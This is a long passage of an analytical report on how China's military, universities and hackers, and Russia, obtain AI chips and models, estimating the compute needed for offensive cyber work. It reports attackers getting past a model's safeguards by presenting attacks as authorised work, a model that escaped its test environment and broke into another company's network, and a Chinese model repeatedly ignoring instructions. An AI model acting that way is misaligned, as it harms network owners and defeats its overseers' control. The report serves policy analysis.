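Other units wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis, control of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools, a small number on a platform with about 25,000 new notices a day. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders but could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen.

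Some PLA requests combined Chinese models with American chips. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signals, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model needs 140 gigabytes, which just fits in the memory of two H100s. Sixteen would be enough to run several copies or adapt the model to the laboratory's own data.

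McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, mostly for installation at the buyer's own site. Some of the requested chips are under export restrictions and others are not, and the researchers say they cannot estimate how much American hardware the PLA uses. Outsiders also have trouble checking individual cases, because Probasco and colleagues left out references to specific requests that are sensitive and no longer online.

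### Universities

University records are often more specific. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. Washington had begun to license some H200 sales to China that January, but blacklisted buyers still faced almost automatic refusal.

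The H200s were for the university's management school, which is unlikely to do weapons research. In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning. If each contract covered one server, the school paid about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour. Buying eight H200s at the management school's price would have cost about eight times as much as one contract. With sixteen H200s, a small team could adapt an existing model for cyber work. The records don't show whether the school was working on attack, defence or ordinary academic research.

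Baptista's review of 26 records found similar purchases elsewhere. Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s, and Shenzhen University bought three H100s. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, argues that academic buyers help to hide ties to the military and intelligence services, but its published examples are weak support for this. They include a hospital's AI platform and a remote-control system for a container terminal, which was still a tender.

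C4ADS also says that its count almost certainly understates the trade, since it covers only about six months and includes only chips that documents explicitly mention (C4ADS (2026) repeats the figure in a longer report on smuggling routes). This is probably right, as a WireScreen study found 54 procurements of advanced AI equipment by Tsinghua University alone in the seven months to May 2026. WireScreen (2026) was more careful in announcing that study than in its announcement about the PLA, and said that it had not established whether the equipment was delivered.

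University purchases are not necessarily military. Even at Northwestern Polytechnical, which has the highest known share among the Seven Sons, only 26% of graduates who found jobs in 2019 went to Chinese defence contractors. A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States told The Wire China that defence contracts were a small part of his old university's work. However, a university can share a finished model or a newly discovered software flaw with the army without moving any chips, and procurement records would not show that.

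### The 474-node cluster

The largest contract in WireScreen's study is much bigger than any of these purchases. NUDT, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded Digital China 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers. If every node held eight A100s, the cluster would have:

474 × 8 = 3,792 chips

At a little over 0.3 of an H100 each, the chips would provide about 1,200 H100e. That is around 0.04% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, but it would be a substantial machine for one military university. In theory, it could repeat the main training run for DeepSeek's V3 in a little over three months. It could also run at least two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on every node, or about 950 in all, each of which could work on a different task.

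It is unknown whether each node contains eight A100s. The price is about 835,000 yuan per node, including a share of the cluster's networking and storage. Wuhan University of Technology paid 86,000 yuan for each of four A100s in 2026. At that price, eight would cost 688,000 yuan and leave 147,000 for everything else, which is tight but possible. The nodes almost certainly don't hold eight H100s each, because those would cost more than 2 million yuan at the price Shenzhen University paid. These GPU prices are from 2026, and NUDT may have paid more or less.

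The price fits Chinese chips equally well. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would have cost between 720,000 and 880,000 yuan in 2026, and Digital China's server brand, 神州鲲泰, sells AI servers built around Huawei processors. A cluster of 3,792 Ascend 910Cs would provide about 2,900 H100e, more than twice as much as the same number of A100s. NUDT may also have wanted a mix of AI and ordinary servers, since it designs supercomputers for scientific work. The tender's technical specification could establish which chips NUDT ordered, and an acceptance record could show whether it received them.

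Until then, the cluster is a poor basis for claims about either Nvidia chips or cyber operations. NUDT trains officers and does research in many fields, including weapons and weather, and WireScreen has announced nothing that connects the cluster to hacking.

### Renting computing power inside China

The PLA can also rent time on restricted chips instead of buying them. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing time. The chips stay in a commercial data centre in China, so American inspectors and customs officers have no delivery to a military address to trace or stop.

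Twenty million yuan, at the price Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school apparently paid, would buy about 1.85 million chip-hours, enough to run around 210 H200s for a year. The same money could buy more time on older chips. The army may not spend the full amount, because this is a framework contract, and the logistics force may have been buying for other units. The computing time could be used for anything from supply planning to training a model.

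Other PLA buyers have looked for the same kind of service. In July 2024 one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. (A core-hour is an hour's use of one processor core, so this is a much smaller amount of computing than 10 million hours on AI chips.)

The US government has little control over these rentals. Its January 2026 rules require safeguards against remote use by military and blacklisted customers, but only for chips exported under that licensing policy, not for chips that a Chinese data centre bought before the controls or obtained from smugglers. The November rule on remote access doesn't help much either, because a Chinese company renting out chips it already has in China is outside American reach. The government can blacklist the company, which makes it harder for it to buy more chips but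 doesn't stop it from running the ones it has.

Renting servers from a domestic provider exposes an offensive cyber unit less than renting abroad, but the provider's staff may still learn who is using them. The unit therefore has reason to keep its most secret work on its own servers and rent only for less sensitive jobs, such as adapting a general model.

### Does the PLA rely on Nvidia?

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that the idea of the PLA relying on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" was "as silly as it is untrue". The company says China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". It also argues that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the numbers in military tenders.

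Nvidia's figure of "a few dozen" chips is too low for what the army has sought. Even if each of the 322 records covered only one chip, and some were repeats, the total would probably be in the hundreds. Nobody has published a count of deliveries, so Nvidia could still be right about how many chips the army has, but the company has given no evidence for its figure. The comparison with 100,000-chip systems is irrelevant to cyber operations, because a unit can run a downloaded model on a single server.

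Nvidia's argument about domestic supply is stronger. Huawei alone expects to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and the military requests on record would use only a tiny part of that. The army is already buying domestic chips. Jamestown found that 100 Trust, a Chinese company whose computing systems are based mainly on Huawei processors, had won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware. Reuters also found that organisations affiliated with the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). Many of the requests CSET collected required domestic technology.

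Yet some units kept requesting Nvidia chips, probably because of performance and software. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a congressional commission found in November that the PLA was seeking the best American chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's products still trailed them. Some programs would also need rewriting for Chinese hardware. Hashcat, for example, is written mainly for graphics processors such as Nvidia's, and Huawei's Ascends are a different kind of chip. A unit with a deadline of a few months may prefer to pay extra for an A100.

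All three parties have interests in the dispute. Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, and evidence of military use makes that harder to get. WireScreen sells tools for tracing Chinese suppliers, so a report about hidden supplier networks also advertises its product. Costello, a former official at the White House's cyber office, briefed the Trump administration and congressional staff on the findings shortly before WireScreen published them. CSET is a university research centre and does not sell chips, but its researchers argue for tighter controls, and McFaul and Bresnick published their article as a House committee prepared to debate such controls.

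The PLA wants some Nvidia chips and has probably obtained some, but the procurement records don't show that it depends on them. If military sites suddenly lost their American chips, some simulation and research projects would be delayed. Cyber units would have to adapt some of their tools, but they could still run Chinese models on Huawei hardware.

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained many of their models on American-designed chips, and the PLA now wants to use those models. CSET's better argument for controls is that restricting the chips could slow the next generation of Chinese models, and so delay the PLA's access to better ones, even if the PLA never installs another Nvidia chip.

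## How compute becomes offensive cyber capability

A cyber unit with access to AI chips can use them in four ways. It can train a new model, adapt an existing one to security work, run many copies of a finished model, or do older jobs such as cracking passwords. The most demanding of these takes thousands of times as many chips as the least demanding:

| Use | Chips needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
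| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands or more | Weeks to months |
| Post-training a large existing model | Hundreds to a few thousand | Days to weeks |
| Running a finished model | About 8 to 16 for each copy | As long as the operation lasts |
| Cracking passwords | 8 or fewer for many jobs | Minutes to years, depending on the password |

### Training a frontier model

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 10^25 operations to train, and the best American models probably took considerably more. At 30% utilisation, 50,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about ten days for a training run of LongCat's size and more than three months for one ten times larger. Failed runs and smaller experiments would add to that time.

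A state that trained its own model could keep the model's abilities secret and make sure it never refused a request. But most of the compute would go into general abilities that Chinese companies already pay to train.

The state might also get a company's best model before the public does. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks it quite possible that China has very good private models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. He was warning against complacency and gave no evidence that such models exist.

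### Post-training on security tasks

Post-training is a more realistic project for a security agency. Suppose an agency wants a model to learn by trial and error on a cyber range. The model uses 48 billion parameters at a time, as LongCat-2.0 does, and makes 100,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six:

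producing the attempts: 10^5 × 10^7 × 48 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 1 × 10^23 operations

learning from them: 10^5 × 10^7 × 48 × 10^9 × 6 ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

The total is about 4% of the compute used to train LongCat-2.0. On 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, the learning would take two weeks at 30% utilisation. Producing the attempts would take another four weeks at 5% utilisation, a plausible rate because the chips spend much of that stage waiting for data from memory. If the attempts were a tenth as long, the whole programme would take about four days.

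The number and length of the attempts are guesses, but even if the agency needed several times more compute than they imply, it would still need far less than a frontier developer. It would probably have more trouble building realistic practice networks. A model learns whatever earns the reward, so if the practice network is unrealistic, it may learn tricks that don't work anywhere else.

### Running many copies

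A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Two servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each have 2,048 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for one copy of the model and the working data of the agents that use it. (An agent here is a model that runs in a loop, using software tools and deciding its next step from the results.) If the agency stored the parameters at half a byte each, one server would be enough.

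One copy of a model can serve many agents at once. A unit with 1,000 chips could run 62 copies at 16 chips each. With 20 agents per copy, it would have more than 1,200 agents working simultaneously.

More agents let the unit attack more targets, or try harder against one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

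1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and on a real network the first few failures may alert the defenders.

### Password cracking and scanning

At least one PLA cyber unit wanted its A100 servers to support password cracking. One or two servers are enough for weak passwords and old hashing methods. More chips help little against strong passwords, because a unit with 95 times as many can crack random passwords only one character longer in the same time.

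Some of the most productive hacking tools need no AI chips. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a system that spread the work of scanning for weaknesses over many ordinary computers. A contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY built it, according to Lee (2026) in *Dark models*, an opinion article on AI in Chinese cyberattacks. The group worked from 2018 to 2026 for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, and its target list included NASA and the US Senate. Engineers had automated this kind of reconnaissance years before AI agents could do it.

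### Open-weight models

A unit that downloads an open-weight model skips training and can remove any safety features the developer built in, though it may not need to. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, it met no refusals on any of its cyber tasks and did not need to modify the model.

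Running the model privately also hides the operation from the developer. An American company can examine the accounts of customers who misuse its service, close them and publish its findings. Moonshot can't take these steps for a copy on someone else's server. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products, so investigators lose a source of evidence even when hackers use a developer's own service.

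### Distillation

Distillation is the other shortcut. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. This gives the student some of the teacher's ability at a lower cost than training from scratch.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among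 the targets.

Training on such data takes very little compute. Ten billion tokens would occupy a 1,000-chip Ascend cluster for a little over three hours, assuming the same 48-billion-parameter model and 30% utilisation. The expensive part is developing the teacher model, which its owner has already paid for. The student must still start from a base model, and training one can take far more data. LongCat-2.0 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, 3,500 times as many.

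SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The number of tokens neither proves nor disproves this. A small set of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, as it did in the Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the companies must still do the base training, which takes most of the compute.

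Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The American complaint is about how the Chinese companies allegedly got their data. Just Security describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that relied on fraudulent accounts and evaded the developers' defences. It argues that Washington should act because the extracted abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services.

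Distillation probably transfers general programming skill better than attack skill, because a public American model with working safeguards will refuse to give many of the answers a hacking unit would most want to copy. The unit would have to add attack skill itself through post-training.

Stealing a model's parameters would avoid the refusals. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) includes Anthropic's reply that the assessments came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had no access to the company's systems. A thief would get the finished model without paying to train it, but would still need enough chips to run it.

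### What China-linked operations ran on

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This is the first well-documented case of compute becoming offensive cyber capability, and the compute was American. The hackers reached Claude through Anthropic's own service, so they could do this with accounts alone, without having AI chips of their own. People still chose the targets and approved important steps, only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up results. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, therefore slightly overstates the change when it treats the campaign as the point at which AI stopped assisting hackers and became the operator.

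In early July 2026, hackers used AI agents to attack the Taiwanese government. Dream, an Israeli security company, found that the hackers had combined two open-source agent frameworks. Up to eight agents worked over four days. Lee reports that they mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The hackers bypassed the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as authorised work.

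Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. The company suspects a link to China, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit. Eight agents would not have needed much hardware, whatever the model was. Two servers with eight H200s each would cost around $2,300 to run for the full four days, at about $1.50 per chip per hour.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hacking groups, has better evidence about the models but less about any single attack. It reported in August 2026 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware development. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The models may well have caused much of the increase, but the groups could also have hired more people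 or received new orders at the same time. A group can use DeepSeek through the company's service or run it on its own machines, so knowing that a group used DeepSeek is not enough to tell whose chips ran it.

Some hackers run AI on their victims' computers. Google's researchers found that China-linked groups were installing models on cloud networks they had broken into, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). This makes the activity harder to detect, and the victim pays for the compute. In another case Google described, attackers used a hacked cloud resource to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login credentials in under six hours. They collected more than 23,800 secrets, including access keys for AI services, which would let them use more computing power at other people's expense.

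### The ARTEX breaches

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of several recent breaches of government networks. The hackers apparently used ARTEX, a tool that a Chinese engineer released that summer for cyberdefence. It directs AI agents through steps that once needed a person, and typically tries many exploits for known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. The developer removed the public code in October, but copies still circulate.

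ARTEX relies entirely on outside AI models, according to an FBI advisory described in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). It illustrates Booz Allen's argument that the risk comes from the whole system of model, tools and surrounding software. A group can improve its attacks by connecting the same tool to a better model, without training one itself.

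Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. Some officials and outside experts thought it likely that such hackers had used the AI tool ARTEX against the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The Chinese Embassy rejected the allegations, and the severity of the breaches is unclear, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (2026).

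The use of ARTEX is poor evidence of who was behind an attack. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Officials would therefore need other evidence, such as the servers the hackers used. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, has shared research on one server that the hackers appeared to rent.

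ARTEX seems to have helped mainly with speed. Officials believe AI let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that this speed reduces stealth and depth. An intelligence service that wants to stay unnoticed in a network for years may therefore still prefer skilled people.

| Operation | Model | Where the model ran | Link to China |
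|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's service | State-sponsored group, with high confidence, according to Anthropic |
| Taiwanese government systems, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Suspected; Taiwan named no culprit |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5, 2026 | DeepSeek and other open models | Unclear | State-affiliated, according to TeamT5 |
| Hacked cloud networks, 2026 | Models the hackers installed | Victims' cloud machines | China-linked, according to Google |
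| System used by the CIA, 2026 | Outside model connected to ARTEX | Unclear | Officials quite confident |
| FBI and Agriculture Department, 2026 | Outside model connected to ARTEX | Unclear | Likely, according to some officials and experts |

All of these operations could have used a model that somebody else trained, and the Claude operation certainly did, so none of them shows that a state built its own training infrastructure. A state could still have a private model that it has not used, or has used without anyone noticing. The commands that investigators usually see reaching a victim's network reveal little about how or where a developer trained the model behind them.

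### Tests of American models

Controlled tests give a better idea of what a model can do alone. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, builds cyber ranges for such tests. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company.

The institute then built harder ranges. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the range's designers modelled the likely threats and reviewed its security, as a careful company would. The two OpenAI models broke into the range without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never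 succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and the median cost was $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

The model also had several advantages. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

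Tests on real products produced more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, includes challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

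### What 1,000 runs would cost

At the median price, 1,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost:

1,000 × $168 = $168,000

The actual cost could be higher, because a few very long runs would raise the average without changing the median. At $1.50 per chip per hour, $168,000 would rent about 156 H200s for a month. The PLA logistics force's $2.8 million contract for computing time would pay for almost 17 such batches.

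But 1,000 runs on a range are not 1,000 break-ins. The cost of each success on a real network is the cost of a run divided by the success rate there, which nobody knows:

| Success rate on real targets | Break-ins from 1,000 runs | Computing cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as on the range | 1,000 | $168 |
| 10% | 100 | $1,680 |
| 1% | 10 | $16,800 |

An intelligence agency could easily afford even $16,800, so computing costs alone would not deter it. The calculation leaves out more serious obstacles. Real defenders can spot an intruder, cut off its access and warn others, so one failed attempt can ruin many later ones. Real networks also differ from one another, whereas the model attacked the same range each time and started with access that an outsider might first have to gain. A state also has to pay people to choose targets, maintain hidden servers and interpret what the agents steal.

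The price may also not apply to Chinese hacking units. It is for an American model with its safeguards off, which OpenAI does not sell to them. A unit that ran its own model would pay for chips and electricity instead of paying a developer's prices, and a weaker model might need many more attempts.

At least some of what AI models can do on a cyber range carries over to real systems. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's working network.

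### Tests of Chinese models

Chinese models were well behind the top American models in the summer of 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test that included turning known software flaws into working attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

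In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the leading model from Z.ai, in 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. In a covert operation, an agent that exceeds its orders could reveal the whole campaign.

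Counting the scenarios a model completed "at least once" can overstate its reliability. GLM-5.3 failed every attempt at ten of the 13 scenarios, so its average success rate can't have been above 23%. GPT-6 Astra, an American model, averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. If the two tests used the same scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least two and a half times as often as GLM-5.3.

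Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed the gap in December. On Doing Life, a range that simulates a small company, it completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version of the range, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better, but the results support the institute's conclusion that the two perform about equally. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

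Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost the same, a 30% success rate means about $140 of computing per success. That figure is more relevant to a foreign hacking unit than GPT-6.2 Astra's $168, because the unit can download Kimi. But Kimi's target was a much easier network, and neither network had defenders.

Martin reports the institute's estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. If that gap holds, an open model could solve Zero Energy between April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

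Chip shortages could make the wait longer. Pukar Hamal, who runs the software company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data it needed for a competitive frontier model. A Moonshot model has since matched one of Anthropic's most restricted models on the British cyber ranges, but the November rental rule threatens the company's supply of training chips. If Moonshot's next major model is late, hackers can keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company cannot withdraw from anyone who has already downloaded it.

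## Russia, North Korea and Iran

Hackers in Russia, North Korea and Iran can download the same open-weight models as hackers in China, but their governments have far fewer chips to run them on. Russia has some clusters of Nvidia chips, bought before the full-scale war in Ukraine or smuggled since, and is looking for Chinese chips. The best evidence on North Korea is of hackers learning to run small models, which takes very little hardware. The evidence that Iranian hackers use American AI services is stronger than the evidence that Iran has many AI chips of its own.

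### Russia's Nvidia clusters

Until February 2022, Russian companies could buy Nvidia chips openly. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* lists seven Russian supercomputers in the world rankings, five of which belong to the internet company Yandex and the state-owned Sberbank. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, uses A100s. The article lists it as having 1,592 nodes, but this is probably the number of chips, because its speed of 21.5 PFLOPS would then be 13.5 trillion operations a second per chip, which is normal for an A100 at the 64-bit precision the rankings use. That many A100s provide about 500 H100e.

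Moscow State University's MSU-270, which opened in August 2023, is the best-documented Russian supercomputer from the sanctions period. *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024), an investigation by the independent Russian science outlet T-invariant, traced its parts through procurement records. The university paid about 2.8 billion roubles to a Russian contractor, Argo Technology East, in two tenders with no other bidder. The documents listed the parts under the brand Solar Peak, which does not exist on the world market. Separate product declarations named the supplier as Greatzc Technology, a Hong Kong company that also sells on AliExpress. T-invariant found that the specifications matched Nvidia products and, for the network switches, Huawei's.

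The price and the contractor are fairly certain because they come from official records. The identity of the chips is an inference, though a good one, and a former university employee also told T-invariant that the servers contain Nvidia cards. T-invariant puts the cost at $25 million to $28 million, while The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter* gives $37.4 million, apparently because they used different exchange rates.

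The university's rector said MSU-270 might be the second or third most powerful computer in the world. He was probably comparing its 400 "AI petaflops" with the world rankings, where 400 petaflops would then have placed third. But the rankings count 64-bit operations, while "AI petaflops" usually counts operations at 16-bit or lower precision, which Nvidia's chips perform many times faster. The university did not publish the precision it used. If the figure refers to ordinary 16-bit speed, the machine provides about 400 H100e. If it is based on Nvidia's marketing figure of 5 AI petaflops for a server with eight A100s, the machine has 80 such servers and provides about 200 H100e.

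A larger supply may have come through India. Wccftech, summarising a Bloomberg report, reports that the Indian drug company Shreya Life Sciences allegedly shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia for up to $300 million. Each server has room for eight accelerators. The price, up to about $270,000 per server, would cover eight H100s and the rest of the machine, so the shipments could have contained up to about 8,900 H100s. The number may be lower, since Dell also sells this model with AMD chips.

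| Machine, shipment or plan | Published figure | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's Chervonenkis | 1,592 A100s | 500 |
| MSU-270 | 400 "AI petaflops" | 200 to 400 |
| Servers shipped through India | 1,111 servers | Up to 8,900 |
| National target for 2030 | 1 exaflop | 15,000 to 25,000 |

The target in the last row comes from Russia's national AI strategy. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the government plans to raise the country's computing power from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030. The starting figure nearly equals the combined speed of the seven ranked supercomputers, so the target probably counts 64-bit operations too. If so, 1 exaflop would take 15,000 H100s at their peak speed, or perhaps 25,000 at the speeds they reach in practice. Even 25,000 H100s would provide less than a third of the computing power that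 Aolani was installing in Malaysia for ByteDance alone.

### The grey market

Russia's grey market for AI chips is active but small by Chinese standards. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* cites an estimate that Russian buyers spent 62.7 billion roubles (about $800 million) on accelerators in 2025, up roughly 20% in a year. That would have bought 32,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 1% of the computing power ChinaTalk found in Chinese hands. Russia actually added much less computing power than this, because the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a gaming card, and smuggled chips cost more than the list price.

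Nvidia cards made up about 84% of the units sold. They arrive through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India, and some are recent models. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian-assembled server, announced in December 2025, that supports up to 20 H200s, but the advertisement doesn't show how many the company can deliver.

T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* argues that grey imports leave Russia two to three years behind and work badly for large orders. A buyer can collect a few thousand chips from many small traders, but an order for 200,000 would attract attention, and the authorities would close the route. This seems right for anyone trying to build a frontier cluster, though these limits matter much less to a hacking unit that wants 16 chips.

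### Why Russia cannot make its own

Russian companies can design processors but have nowhere to manufacture advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan made the country's two main processor families, Elbrus and Baikal, until it stopped shipments in 2022. More than 300,000 Baikal processors, finished or half-finished, remained in Taiwan. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that the Russian government then looked at moving production to SMIC and Hua Hong in China, but the foundries were unwilling because they feared American sanctions.

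Reports differ on how advanced a chip Russia hopes to make domestically by 2030. Sokolov gives 28 nm, while *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* (Tom's Hardware) gives 65 nm. Either would be far behind the 7 nm-class chips that SMIC already produces in volume.

On 28 November 2026, Sberbank presented a prototype processor that does its arithmetic with light. Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026) gives its speed as just over 1 trillion operations a second, about one two-thousandth of an H100's at 8-bit precision. The bank also owns 49.8% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element makes chips for weapons and industry, not data centres.

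### Sberbank and Huawei's order book

In May 2026, during President Putin's visit to China, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said the bank hoped to run GigaChat, its main AI model, on Chinese chips, but he did not name a supplier (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model*). Huawei's Ascend 950 is the obvious candidate.

Huawei has few AI chips to spare. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR, almost half of the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent also want the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, a chip takes about eight months from the start of wafer production, so wafers started for Sberbank in May would not have become chips until January 2027. With memory also short, Huawei could fill a large Russian order only by making a Chinese customer wait. That customer would probably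 buy more in later years, and selling to it would not expose Huawei to new sanctions over Russia.

A small purchase would be easier, since a trader could resell a thousand chips without Huawei's help.

VTB, another state-controlled Russian bank, began installing Chinese graphics processors in March 2026 for tasks such as speech recognition and text analysis, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*. VTB says the processors work reliably and required few changes to its systems, but it has not disclosed who made them or how many it has. An engineer told T-invariant that running existing models on such chips is quite feasible but that creating new models is much harder, as Chinese developers have also found.

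### Borrowed models

Russian developers mostly avoid training models from scratch. CSIS finds that they build government and military applications on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this costs up to 90% less than training from scratch. The Russia Program cites reports that some models from Yandex and Sberbank are also built on Chinese models.

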